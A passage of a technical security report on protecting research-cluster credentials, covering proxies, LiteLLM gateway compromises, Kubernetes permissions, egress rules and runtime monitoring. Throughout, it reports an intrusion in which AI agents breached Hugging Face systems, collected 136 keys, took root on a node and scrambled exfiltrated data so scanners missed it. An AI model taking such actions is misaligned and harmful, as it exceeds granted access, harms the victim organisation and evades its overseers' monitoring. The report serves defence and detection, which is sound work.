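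This sidecar requires no login because it accepts requests from inside its own pod, so a malicious package there could use it as well as the agent. The package can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but it can send requests through the sidecar for as long as it runs. If the sidecar gets its key from a Kubernetes Secret, a colleague who can create pods in the namespace could also mount the Secret directly. Running the proxy in a separate namespace avoids this, but pods then have to log in to it, for example with their service account tokens.

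A proxy can reduce misuse by accepting only certain requests. *CapSeal* (2026), a research design for AI agents, requires web requests to fit a set structure and SSH commands to follow a template and go to approved machines. The paper argues that an agent shouldn't hold a key, because a malicious prompt could make it reveal the key in a log or a message to another tool. A proxy with such rules could let the researcher's job record results in her tracker but refuse requests to delete experiments or download other people's models.

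Tailscale makes a broader case for proxies in its review of the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents read a store of 136 keys. It considers two ways to get rid of long-lived credentials. The first is a secret manager that issues temporary credentials and never releases the permanent ones behind them. Tailscale acknowledges that this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain, and adds, "When security requires work, people don't do it." It prefers the second, a proxy, and sells one called Border0, which it acquired a few months before the intrusion.

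Tailscale claims that Border0, fully deployed, would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys and would have logged every attempt to use one, but nobody has tested this. The agents might still have sent requests through the proxy from the machines they controlled, though Hugging Face could then have cut them off at the proxy without replacing the keys. Tailscale admits that most of its customers haven't looked at the product yet, so there is little evidence on whether a proxy is less work than temporary credentials.

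A proxy works well for credentials to a tracker or a hosted model, because the requests are small and the proxy can check them easily. Training data may run to many terabytes, and sending it through a proxy could slow the job down. Workload identity is probably the better choice for that data because the pod can read directly from cloud storage.

### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

The main objection to a proxy is that it puts many keys in one place. Attacks on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language-model providers, show how serious this can be. LiteLLM holds an organisation's provider keys and issues users "virtual keys" that work only at the gateway.

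In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on one such gateway. The intruders probably got in by combining two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that could let an attacker bypass the login. They read the gateway's environment variables, which can contain provider keys, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. They used the database password to copy the records of models and virtual keys. They added an SSH key so that they could return, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

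By taking over the gateway, these intruders could get the provider keys behind all the virtual keys, whereas a thief who took over one researcher's pod might have got a single virtual key with a spending limit. Microsoft does not report how many gateways attackers have compromised in this way.

Replacing the keys may not help if the intruders still have access. In a second case, Microsoft found that attackers had altered RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with language models, to send them every new provider key a user entered. A laboratory that rotated its keys on such a server would have given the attackers the new ones too, so it would first need to remove the intruders or rebuild the server.

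Many gateways have much simpler weaknesses. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted the default master key or required no login. An attacker could gain administrator access to any of these, then use another flaw to run code as root. Wiz, Shriki's employer, also found that LiteLLM's login check for AI tools accepted any token. LiteLLM's developers have fixed these flaws, but attackers have exploited the faulty login check on Wiz's honeypots. The survey covered only public gateways, so the share may differ for those inside a laboratory's network.

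An administrator can also tell LiteLLM to forward requests to any address, including the metadata service. The developers don't regard this as a vulnerability and have left it in place, so a stolen master key can still lead to the gateway's cloud credentials. A gateway can therefore be a valuable target even if it stores no provider keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace found cryptocurrency mining on a LiteLLM machine whose cloud identity gave it permission to use Amazon's hosted models.

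Installing updates promptly protects against known flaws, but a new release can itself be malicious. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious release that stole credentials through start-up hooks, code that runs whenever Python starts. Researchers also install LiteLLM as a library in their own notebooks, so the release could have stolen keys there too. Eight days before that report, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) had urged users to install a patch immediately. A laboratory therefore has to install security fixes quickly while checking that each release is genuine and safe.

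Whether a gateway makes a laboratory safer depends partly on what it replaces. If fifty pods hold the same provider key, an attacker can steal it by getting into any one of them, so moving the key to a gateway leaves one place to defend instead of fifty. But a shared gateway adds a risk if each team has its own keys, because a single break-in then exposes every team. Separate gateways for each team would limit this risk but require maintaining more servers.

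Microsoft advises organisations to protect a gateway as carefully as their most sensitive secret stores, give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and keep provider keys in a secret manager instead of environment variables. Using a secret manager would have kept the provider keys out of the environment variables, which these intruders read first. But the gateway still needs permission to fetch the keys, so an attacker who can run code on it can request them too, though the manager would log the requests.

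## Least privilege and network limits

A malicious package in a training pod can use every credential the pod can use, however the laboratory stores or issues them. Least privilege limits what those credentials can do, and network rules limit which systems the package can contact and where it can send anything it steals.

### How people, pods and cloud identities get permissions

A Kubernetes permission pairs an action with a type of object, such as "list Secrets" or "create pods". An administrator collects permissions in a role, then writes a binding that gives the role to a person, a group or a service account. The binding also sets the scope, either one namespace or the whole cluster. A monitoring program that can read Secrets only in its own namespace is a modest risk, but a cluster-wide binding for the same role lets it read every project's Secrets.

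Cloud providers have their own permission systems, in which policies define which identity may take which action on which resource. Policies can contain wildcards, which save typing but often grant too much. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives the example of a single wildcard that grants all 106 actions on Amazon's S3 storage service, when most applications need only a few. Amazon supplies ready-made policies and can change them without asking the customer. In December 2021, it accidentally gave its support service permission to read customers' stored files.

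User accounts need limits too. Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets* describes attackers who tried lists of user names and passwords against cloud accounts in the education sector. In one case, they used a guest account to start more than 200 containers and mine cryptocurrency. The account would have been of little use to them without permission to create cloud resources.

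Some Kubernetes permissions are more dangerous than they look. *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the high-risk ones into 13 families, which include creating tokens for other service accounts, running commands in other pods, changing a node's settings and editing roles. Few researchers know all this, and administrators also struggle with permissions. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,613 posts about configuration problems on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and access and privileges was the largest category, at 23.8%. That figure reflects what people ask about and doesn't measure how many clusters have the problem.

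### Admission rules

A role can let a researcher create pods, but it can't control what she puts in the pod template. Anyone who can create an ordinary pod can therefore also create a privileged one, unless an admission rule forbids it. Kubernetes applies admission rules after it checks the user's identity and whether their role allows the request. Some rules change the request, for example by adding a missing setting, and others accept or reject it. A rule against privileged pods would have blocked the pod that gave agents root on a Hugging Face node. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had described the same route three years earlier.

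In *KubeFence*, Cesarano and Natella (2025) tested how much protection roles provide on their own. They ran five applications, including MLflow, recorded each one's requests to the Kubernetes API, and used a tool to find the smallest role each one needed. They then added 15 dangerous settings, one at a time, to each application's normal requests. Eight exploited known flaws, and seven were misconfigurations, such as running a container as root. The minimal roles blocked none of the resulting 75 requests.

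KubeFence, the researchers' own filter, blocked all 75. It compares each field of a request with the fields that the application's installation files use. It added 27 to 85 milliseconds to a deployment, and the researchers report that legitimate requests still worked.

The roles could not pass this test because they can't check the fields in question. Kubernetes' built-in check, which was not part of the comparison, would also reject several of the 15 settings, including privileged containers. KubeFence suits applications that always start the same way. Researchers change their job templates more often, so a laboratory would probably do better with a short list of forbidden settings than with a filter that allows only previously seen settings.

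### A minimum for a training job

Most training jobs need very few permissions.

| Item | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A service account and cloud identity for this project only | A thief gets one project's access |
| Kubernetes API | No service account token, unless the code calls the API | Most training code never does |
| Training data | Read | The job has no reason to change it |
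| Output | Write, in the project's own folder | The job must save checkpoints |
| Pods | No right to create them | Creating a pod gives access to the namespace's Secrets |
| Shared images, packages and models | Read | Other projects run them |

A job can usually reach its storage without the ordinary service account token, because workload identity on some clouds uses a separate token. A job that starts other jobs is an exception. The laboratory could give the right to create pods to a small submission service that accepts only approved templates, rather than to the training code.

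If all of a project's jobs share one identity, a malicious package in one job can read the other jobs' data. Giving each job its own identity would be safer, but someone has to create and remove all of those identities. Even then, permissions can't stop the package from reading the data that its own job needs.

### One compromised pod among 40 projects

Suppose a laboratory has 40 projects, each with its own data store. To save work, an administrator creates one storage identity and lets every project's pods use it. A malicious package in any pod can then read all 40 stores. If each project had its own identity, the package could read only the store of the project it was running in.

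Suppose all 40 projects start their jobs from a common image, and every project can write to the registry that holds it because researchers sometimes need to add a library. The package still can't open the other 39 stores itself, but it can replace the common image with one that contains its own code. When another project next starts a job, the code runs with that project's identity and reads its data. Once every project has started a job, the attacker has reached all 40 stores.

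| Arrangement | Stores within reach of one compromised pod |
|---|---|
| One shared storage identity | 40 |
| Separate identities | 1 |
| Separate identities, and every project can write to the registry | 1 directly and 39 through the image |
| Separate identities, and one project can write to the registry | 40 from that project, 1 from any other |

In the last arrangement, an attacker who breaks into a randomly chosen project can reach about two stores on average, because (40 + 39 × 1) ÷ 40 = 1.975. The one project that can write to the registry needs much stronger protection than the rest.

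To find the problem, the administrator has to treat permissions as a graph. She draws an arrow from one thing to another whenever someone who controls the first can gain control of the second, then follows the arrows from a compromised pod. Here they lead from the pod to the image, then to the other projects' pods, and then to those projects' data. A review of each identity's storage permissions would miss this path, because every identity can still open exactly one store.

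The graph also shows which connections to remove. Removing the projects' write access to the registry protects 39 stores at once. Alternatively, a project can name its image by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, so that an altered image won't start under the old name. If 30 of the other 39 projects do this, nine remain reachable. Shared home directories, source repositories and package mirrors can connect projects in the same way.

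### Chains of permissions in real applications

*Take Over the Whole Cluster* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that chain together the permissions of software that administrators install to extend Kubernetes. KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines, ran one component on every node and let it change the settings of any node. Another component could list every Secret in the cluster. An attacker with root on one node could use the first component's token to mark all other nodes as unavailable. Kubernetes would then move the second component to the attacker's node, where the attacker could take its token and read the Secrets.

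The two components can come from different applications. Kubewarden's controller could also list Secrets, but it might be running on any node. An attacker needed a different application to bring it within reach, so someone reviewing either application alone could have judged it safe. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami, 2022) makes the related point that the most useful permissions on a captured node mainly belong to the pods running there.

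Three studies, including the one behind KubeKeeper, counted applications with risky permissions.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 153 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes | Permissions that could help an attacker on one node take over the cluster | 51 projects (33%) |
| Gu and colleagues | 108 applications from CNCF projects | Permissions that the code doesn't need and that an attacker in one pod could exploit | 50 applications (46%) |
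| Rostamipoor and colleagues | 498 applications, including 176 CNCF projects | Any permission that could expose Secrets, with optional settings turned on | 202 applications (41%) |

*EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to a malicious package, because it assumes an attacker who controls only a pod and doesn't have to escape from it. Their tool compares the permissions an application requests with what its code does, and 94.6% of the tool's reports were correct. In their sample, Rostamipoor and colleagues found 170 applications that could read Secrets directly and 159 that could create or change pods or similar objects, but they didn't check whether the applications needed their permissions.

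The three samples overlap, so their similar percentages do not independently confirm one another. The samples also cover software that administrators install, not researchers' training jobs. But research clusters run such software too, and a token stolen from one of these programs can lead to control of the whole cluster, the attack that SANS's *Kubernetes* addresses.

Yang and colleagues also found risky permissions in 17 of the 47 add-ons that four large cloud providers offered for managed clusters, and all four providers confirmed the findings. By the time of publication, developers had fixed only 10 of the 51 CNCF projects.

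### What valid credentials allow on managed training platforms

Many laboratories rent a managed platform such as Amazon's SageMaker, which runs notebooks and training jobs and keeps a registry of models. Hawkins has carried out attacks for IBM's clients, and he needed no software flaw once he had valid credentials. He lists the permissions required for three of these attacks.

| Attack on SageMaker | Permissions | Result |
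|---|---|---|
| Steal a model | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | A copy of the model |
| Poison a model | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to S3 | The attacker's code runs when someone deploys the model |
| Alter a notebook's start-up script | Full access to SageMaker | Root on the notebook's machine |

Read-only access is enough to steal a model here, though administrators often treat it as harmless. The poisoning attack required no permission to change the registry, because the registry's entry only points to a file in storage. Some model formats can run code when a program loads them, so the attacker only had to replace that file. In the laboratory's graph, write access to a storage folder therefore leads to the machines that run its models. Hawkins carried out a similar attack on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning with an access token phished from a data scientist.

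Hawkins calls these permissions the minimum, but they are Amazon's ready-made policies, and the S3 ones cover all of an account's storage. If an identity could read and write only one project's folder, an attacker using it could presumably steal or poison that project's models, but not anyone else's. Hawkins also recommends checking that model files haven't changed and accepting connections to model storage only from known addresses.

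### Stolen tokens and unused identities

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, investigated a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 and linked it to a North Korean group. The attackers took over a developer's workstation through phishing and used his open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a service account that had broad permissions and was used for automated deployment. The attackers used this token to list Secrets and plant a backdoor in another pod, then moved into the exchange's cloud systems and stole millions. Narrower permissions for either the developer or the service account might have stopped the attack.

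It is harder to tell how common such thefts are. Unit 42 saw signs of possible token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025, and reports that attacks involving Kubernetes rose 282% in a year. That rise matches the increase in its alerts related to token theft, from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. But 59% of the 2025 alerts came in December, when attackers were exploiting a new flaw in popular web software. Between January and November, alerts were up 70% on the same months of 2024. Alerts are also not confirmed thefts, and 50 customers produced 97.6% of the 2025 total.

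Attackers also target unused identities, because their misuse is likely to go unnoticed. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that 51% of workload identities had been completely inactive over the past year. Microsoft uses "workload identity" for any identity that belongs to software, not only for the token exchange described earlier. The report didn't include a sample size or define "inactive". An earlier Microsoft report put the share above 80%. According to a sponsored Axios article, *New Microsoft report outlines proactive multicloud security strategies*, the company once counted an identity as inactive if it had not logged in or used a permission for 90 days.

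The two percentages may rest on different definitions and customers, so they don't show that the problem is shrinking. An inactive identity is dangerous only if it still has permissions and an attacker can get its credentials. Research projects end often and leave identities behind, so a laboratory can remove many of them without disrupting anyone's work. It should first check whether any are still needed for work that runs rarely, such as a yearly evaluation.

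### Outbound network rules

Kubernetes normally lets a pod contact any address. An administrator can instead block all outgoing connections except those to a list of destinations that jobs may use, a policy called default denial. In December 2025, Unit 42 saw attackers try to send cloud credential files from containers to their own servers with ordinary web requests. Default denial would have blocked these requests, because no laboratory would have listed the attackers' servers.

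Privilege and network limits have to be in place before an attack. In an attack that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package entered a pod that was serving a model. The installation looked normal because pods in production machine-learning clusters install packages thousands of times a day, which is also why administrators can seldom block package sources altogether.

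Standard Kubernetes network policies identify outside destinations by IP address. Large storage services and model hubs use many addresses, which change and may also serve other customers. Laboratories therefore often send traffic through a proxy that checks the destination's domain name. Even then, an attacker can send stolen data out through an approved destination.

| Approved destination | How data could leave | Stricter rule |
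|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | The mirror forwards requests to the internet, and a request can carry data | A store filled in advance, with no outside connection |
| Cloud storage | The package uploads data to the attacker's account on the same service | Access only to the laboratory's own storage |
| Model hub | The package uploads data to the attacker's repository | An internal copy that allows only downloads |
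| Experiment tracker | The package records data as results in the attacker's account | A proxy that always uses the laboratory's account |
| Name lookup (DNS) | The package hides data in the names it looks up | Answers only for approved names |

The agents in the July intrusion used two of these outbound routes, a package service and someone else's cloud storage. A rule that approves a whole storage service allows both a researcher to save a checkpoint and a thief to copy a dataset, since both send large files to the same provider.

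Network restrictions on the data store help when credentials leak. If the store accepts connections only from the laboratory's network, a thief can't use a copied credential from elsewhere. A malicious package still running in the pod can use it, but also needs a way to send the data out of the network.

### Removing permissions automatically

Administrators often grant too many permissions because they don't know what a program will need. Many tools therefore compare the permissions an identity has with those it has used. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) presents one for Kubernetes. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) describes a research tool that uses a log of past requests to narrow each access rule and is designed to keep the system working.

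Logs can omit actions that an identity performed and include ones it wasn't allowed to perform. According to the consultancy Private DevOps' *Least privilege IAM without blocking your team*, Amazon's record of when an identity last used each action leaves out reads of stored files, which are most of what a training job does with its data. The record also includes failed attempts, so an entry doesn't prove that the identity had access.

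A log can also miss a permission that a job rarely needs. Suppose a job reads its old checkpoints only after a crash, and 5% of runs crash. The chance that a log of 20 runs contains no crash is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A tool that relied on such a log would remove the permission, and the job could not resume after its next crash. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that a policy generated from recent activity may be too strict.

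Another method is to work out the necessary permissions from the program's code. Yeboah-Duako and Datta did this for 789 open-source applications made of small functions that run on demand in Amazon's cloud, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. Policies shared by all of an application's functions granted about 96 times as many permissions as necessary, compared with 3.6 times where each function had its own policy. This supports giving each project its own identity, although developers who write separate policies may simply be more careful.

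Yang and colleagues warn that removing a permission an application needs may crash it, and they advise its maintainers to review the code carefully first. A laboratory that reduces permissions automatically should therefore test the result before relying on it and be able to restore the old policy quickly.

Training code may be harder to analyse than small cloud functions, because researchers change it often and may choose data paths and packages only when the job starts. But a typical job uses only a few kinds of resource, so an administrator can write a short policy by hand and reuse it for every project.

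### What strict rules cost researchers

A missing permission or blocked destination can waste a lot of computing time. Suppose a job starts on eight GPUs in the evening and one of its libraries tries to download a small file from an unapproved site. If the job hangs for ten hours before anyone notices, the laboratory loses 80 GPU-hours. A job that fails immediately wastes less computing time, but the researcher still has no results in the morning.

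Approval also takes time. If adding a site takes two days and the experiment would take an afternoon, the researcher has a strong reason not to ask. She might borrow a colleague's broader credential, or move the data to a personal cloud account where the laboratory has no controls. Either would leave the data less safe than a somewhat looser rule she would follow. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's users reacted similarly to awkward encryption. Even OpenAI allowed exceptions to its network rules.

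A laboratory can avoid some of this by dividing a job into two stages. The first pod downloads the packages and models, and has internet access but no laboratory credentials or private data. The training pod then gets the private data and the downloaded files, but no internet access. A malicious package can still run in the training pod, but it has far fewer ways to send anything out. Researchers can download new software without waiting for approval, although code that fetches files during training will need changes.

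A short trial run before the full job would reveal most missing permissions while leaving only one GPU idle. For the rest, the laboratory can let a project lead approve an exception that expires after a few days. Changes that affect other projects, such as write access to the common image registry, need a slower review.

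## Runtime monitoring of notebooks and pods

Least privilege and network limits still let a malicious package do anything the researcher's own job may do. Runtime monitoring is meant to detect such a package while it runs. Detection is difficult in research because ordinary jobs also install unfamiliar software, read credentials and contact outside services.

### Four sources of evidence

Operating-system events show what processes do on a node. Many current monitors collect these events with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the Linux kernel when a chosen event occurs. According to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), these programs can observe new processes, file operations and network activity without changing the monitored software. They are harder for the monitored process to tamper with because they run outside it, but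 an attacker with root on the node may still be able to turn them off.

Notebook activity means logins, kernel starts and the code in each cell. Records of this activity can link an action to the cell that caused it, which operating-system events can't do reliably because one kernel process runs all the cells in a notebook. Jupyter's own logs contain little of this information, so a laboratory has to add software to collect it.

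Kubernetes audit logs record requests to the Kubernetes API, including who made each request and whether Kubernetes allowed it. Administrators who run their own cluster have to turn these logs on. Cloud identity logs record which identity made each request to the cloud provider and the IP address it came from.

Suppose the researcher installs a malicious package from a notebook cell. Each source would record a different part of what follows.

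| What happens | Operating-system events | Notebook activity | Kubernetes audit log | Cloud identity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell installs the package | New processes and files | The install command | Nothing | Nothing |
| The package reads an environment variable in its own process | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| It opens the service account token file | The file read | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
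| It asks the metadata service for credentials | The connection | Nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| It lists the namespace's Secrets | A connection to the API | Nothing | The request and its result | Nothing |
| A thief uses the cloud credentials elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The request and its source address |

The second row is a serious gap because so many keys reach pods as environment variables. A process can read its environment from memory without making a system call. If the variable holds the researcher's tracker key, the first sign of theft may appear in the tracker's log, which none of the four sources includes.

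Stronger isolation can also hide events from monitoring. A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel, so a monitor in the node's kernel can't track individual processes inside it. A laboratory that moves its riskiest jobs into virtual machines has to put a monitor inside each one or accept less detail about those jobs.

### What remains after a pod is deleted

When Kubernetes deletes a pod, it also removes the container's files and its logs on the node. The contents of memory disappear when the processes stop. Kubernetes keeps its own records of pod events, such as starts and crashes, for only an hour by default. If a researcher learns on Monday that a key leaked from Friday's job, she may have only her checkpoints and whatever records the laboratory had already sent elsewhere.

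Those records have to leave the node while the pod is still running. A node reuses process numbers, so a record that process 3120 opened a token file is of little use a week later unless it also includes the pod, namespace and image. Nodes should be able to add records to the central store but not change old ones. The store also needs its own protection, because the secrets that agents read at OpenAI in July included credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

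Storing every monitored event is expensive. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded sessions of an AI agent working inside a container. They collected only 15 kinds of event, but each session still produced about 3,500 events on average. At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day would produce 35 million records daily.

Investigators may also have to decode the data they captured. Miggo, a security vendor, reports that the agents in the July intrusion split, scrambled and compressed their data. Hugging Face's first automated scan of the captured data found very few secrets, and investigators recovered about four times as much after they reproduced the agents' decoding. A monitor that searches outgoing traffic for strings that look like keys would also miss secrets encoded this way.

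### The 86-second theft

The theft in which credentials left a cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived also shows how hard monitoring can be. The attacker took the pod's identity credentials without needing a catalogued software flaw or a container escape. Sharma and Sedai, who work on Defender for Cloud, a monitoring product that Microsoft sells, described the theft in March 2026 after reconstructing it from records of Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service.

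A pod of this type can expose its service account token and cloud identity. It may also expose build-system credentials for software registries and model repositories, which could let an attacker tamper with later releases. Sharma and Sedai argue that an attacker can get all three kinds of credential from one pod, when reaching them would normally take several steps.

Neither the installation nor the request for credentials looked unusual. Frameworks download packages when they start, notebooks rebuild their environments and model servers update themselves while running. Security teams have learned to ignore these events. The request for credentials went to the metadata service, which legitimate software in such pods also calls at the same address and with the same headers.

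In the incidents that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, the attackers' code also arrived through the normal deployment process. An attacker took over a build-system identity, altered a model file and uploaded it under its existing tag with a legitimate signature. The deployment system then released it as designed. Almost every production system that Sharma and Sedai analysed loaded model files without scanning them first.

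Sharma and Sedai conclude that detection has to happen before the file reaches the pod. A monitor inside the cluster could also check the order of events. If a process started by the package installer requests cloud credentials and then contacts an address the pod has never used, the sequence is more suspicious than any one step alone.

The case doesn't show how fast such thefts usually are. Sharma and Sedai write that breaches lasting hours or days are still the norm, and they don't identify the victim or describe what the attacker did with the credentials. But a defence that depends on a person reading an alert would probably be too slow to stop a theft this fast, or the Marimo attacker's eight-second final run. Cloud identity logs would not help in time either, because they often arrive several minutes after the request.

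### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical laboratory, jobs install 10,000 packages a day, and one installation every 100 days is malicious. A detector that flags 99% of malicious installations and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each malicious installation it caught.

In 100 days there are a million installations. The detector will almost certainly flag the malicious one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or ten a day. If p is the share of installations that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

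pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f) = 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the staff will spend 250 hours finding one attack or, more likely, stop checking. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Requiring a second signal is more practical. Suppose the laboratory raises an alarm only if the detector flags an installation and someone then uses one of the pod's credentials from a new location. Suppose also that 80% of thieves use the credentials from a new location, while the others use them from inside the pod. Of the 1,000 harmless installations that the detector flags, 1% happen to be followed by credential use from a new location, for instance because a researcher is travelling.

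| Rule | False alarms in 100 days | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious installation alone | 1,000 | 99% | About 1,010 |
| Both signals, with a 1% coincidence rate | 10 | 79% | About 13 |
| Both signals, with a 10% coincidence rate | 100 | 79% | About 126 |

Checking ten alarms would take 2.5 hours instead of 250. But the laboratory would miss about one attack in five, and would detect the others only after the thief had started using the credential.

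The last row shows what happens if the two signals are correlated. A researcher who has just moved to a new project may install unfamiliar packages and also work from a new machine, setting off both signals more often than chance would suggest. Storage credentials that only pods use are a better choice for the second signal than a researcher's own login, because pods normally connect from a few known addresses. If the data store already refuses connections from other addresses, a refused request can serve as the second signal without the thief getting any data.

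### Elastic's rules and Mitiga's simulation

Elastic matched public descriptions of the July intrusion to its existing rules. The rules draw on several sources of evidence, because no single log covers the whole attack.

| Stage of the intrusion | Where to look | Example of what an Elastic rule detects |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset worker runs the agents' code | Operating-system events | A web server starts an unexpected program |
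| Agents request tokens for another service account | Kubernetes audit log | Someone creates a token through the API |
| Agents take over a node | Kubernetes audit log | Someone creates a privileged pod |
| Agents collect Secrets | Kubernetes audit log | One caller reads many Secrets in quick succession |
| Agents use stolen cloud credentials | Cloud identity log | One access token appears at several addresses |

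Elastic advises its customers to watch for four outcomes and not to exempt a whole program because it is an approved AI agent or data-processing tool. The outcomes are a worker or web service starting a shell, a downloader or a decoder; a program collecting credentials from environment variables or credential files; unusual use of those credentials; and a new program or AI tool contacting an unusual destination. Elastic says customers can filter out noisy events, such as repeated package installations on a build machine, but should keep the rules for all four outcomes on.

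In the July intrusion, the agents first tried to reach the metadata service through a web address in a dataset, but Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses stopped them. They then got the worker to read local files. A rule written for the first method would have missed the second, although both were attempts to get credentials.

Outcome rules can also miss a theft. The worker returned its environment variables before any agent had run a command on it, so a rule triggered by a new shell would not have fired in time. A rule that detects reads of `/proc/<pid>/environ`, where Linux exposes a process's environment variables, might have caught the theft.

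Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) similarly recommends looking for dataset-processing jobs that unexpectedly read environment variables or contact metadata services, secret stores or internal APIs. This check should work better for a worker that repeats one task than for a notebook. Training jobs probably fall in between. They may install packages and fetch credentials in their first few minutes, but a new program or network destination on the fifth day deserves attention.

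Elastic matched rules to public descriptions of the attack and acknowledges that it did not replay Hugging Face's internal records. The mapping therefore can't establish which rules would have fired, how soon, or how many false alarms would have accompanied them. Elastic also replayed the attack through Attack Discovery, a feature that uses language models to group related alerts, but it used mock data. Grouping alerts is probably easier in data built around a known attack than in the records of a busy cluster.

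Mitiga sells a platform for detecting and containing attacks. Its *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes how the company simulated the Hugging Face intrusion against that platform and assessed the platform on four criteria that it says decide whether anyone stops such an attack. Mitiga chose the attack and the criteria and did the scoring itself. Such an exercise can help the company's engineers find faults, but it can't show that the platform would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, where the systems and background activity were different.

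Hugging Face's alert system linked the right signals but did not escalate them, so better detection might not have been enough. Miggo attributes the lack of escalation to the thousands of low-confidence events that the agents' failed attempts produced each day. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends raising an alert's priority automatically when the number of events jumps, for example when hundreds of logins fail across four systems within ten minutes. In a laboratory, one expired key in a large batch of training jobs could also produce hundreds of failures, but usually on a single system.

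### Tests of monitoring tools

Results from independent tests of container monitors vary widely with the workload. Syairozi and Arizal compared three open-source monitors, Falco, Tetragon and Tracee, in *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools*. They installed each on its own small Kubernetes cluster and ran three scripted attacks 20 times each: a container escape, an attempt to overload a pod, and cryptocurrency mining. All three tools detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

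| Tool | Average time to detect, by attack | Processor use without attacks | Memory use without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco | 1.12 to 1.19 seconds | 0.43 of a core | 397 MB |
| Tetragon | 0.42 to 1.25 seconds | 0.007 of a core | 635 MB |
| Tracee | 1.12 to 1.62 seconds | 0.09 of a core | 573 MB |

This overhead barely changed during the attacks. Each cluster had six virtual processor cores, and Falco used about 7% of that capacity while Tetragon used about 0.1%. A busy research node produces many more events than these nearly idle machines, so its monitor may need more processor time.

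The perfect scores are less informative. The attacks used well-known tools, and none involved stealing a credential. Syairozi and Arizal don't describe the normal activity they used to calculate the false-positive rate. Even 3,000 harmless trials without a false alarm would only suggest, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% produced 1,000 false alarms in the invented laboratory.

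King and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon's cloud business got the opposite result for false alarms. They adapted Falco's default rules to 4,047 recorded sessions of an AI agent, some containing attacks. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or malicious. The rules are designed for a server that runs the same program for months, where a new shell or a hidden temporary file is suspicious. The agent started shells and wrote hidden files as part of its normal work, as many notebook users do.

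The researchers rewrote Falco's rules to apply to their recordings instead of running Falco itself, so a real installation might behave somewhat differently. An administrator would also normally adjust the defaults. Two rules about network connections did fire more often in malicious sessions than in harmless ones. For example, connections to unusual ports appeared in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones.

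Detectors trained on system-call recordings distinguished malicious sessions from harmless ones much better than a count of the Falco rules that fired. King and colleagues measured how often each method gave a malicious session a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Falco count scored 0.57. The trained detectors, using the same recordings, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on types of attack missing from their training data.

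Some of that success may not carry over to a real cluster. The best detector's score fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when the researchers retrained and tested it without most network addresses and temporary file names, suggesting that it relied heavily on those details. Another detector's score fell sharply on a different agent program, mainly because it had learned patterns specific to the first program's temporary files.

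In a separate comparison on attacks through tampered tools, three trained detectors found 82% to 86% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the other sessions. At a 1% rate, a laboratory with 10,000 sessions a day would still get about 100 false alarms daily.

The same study supports combining sources of evidence. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors that saw only the agent's messages and tool descriptions scored 0.59, compared with 0.98 for those that saw system calls. For attacks that planted misleading text in documents, the message-based detectors did better, scoring 0.91 against 0.70. Notebook activity might similarly complement operating-system events, but King and colleagues did not test notebooks.

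*The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared Kubernetes research cluster with more than 420 nodes and 1,400 GPUs, where intruders had mined cryptocurrency through unsecured services that users ran, such as JupyterHub. The operators first relied on alerts for overloaded nodes, but heavy use was often legitimate research, so they switched to Falco, which records the command, image, namespace and pod. Weitzel and colleagues say Falco has made their response faster, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

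### Alerts and automatic blocking

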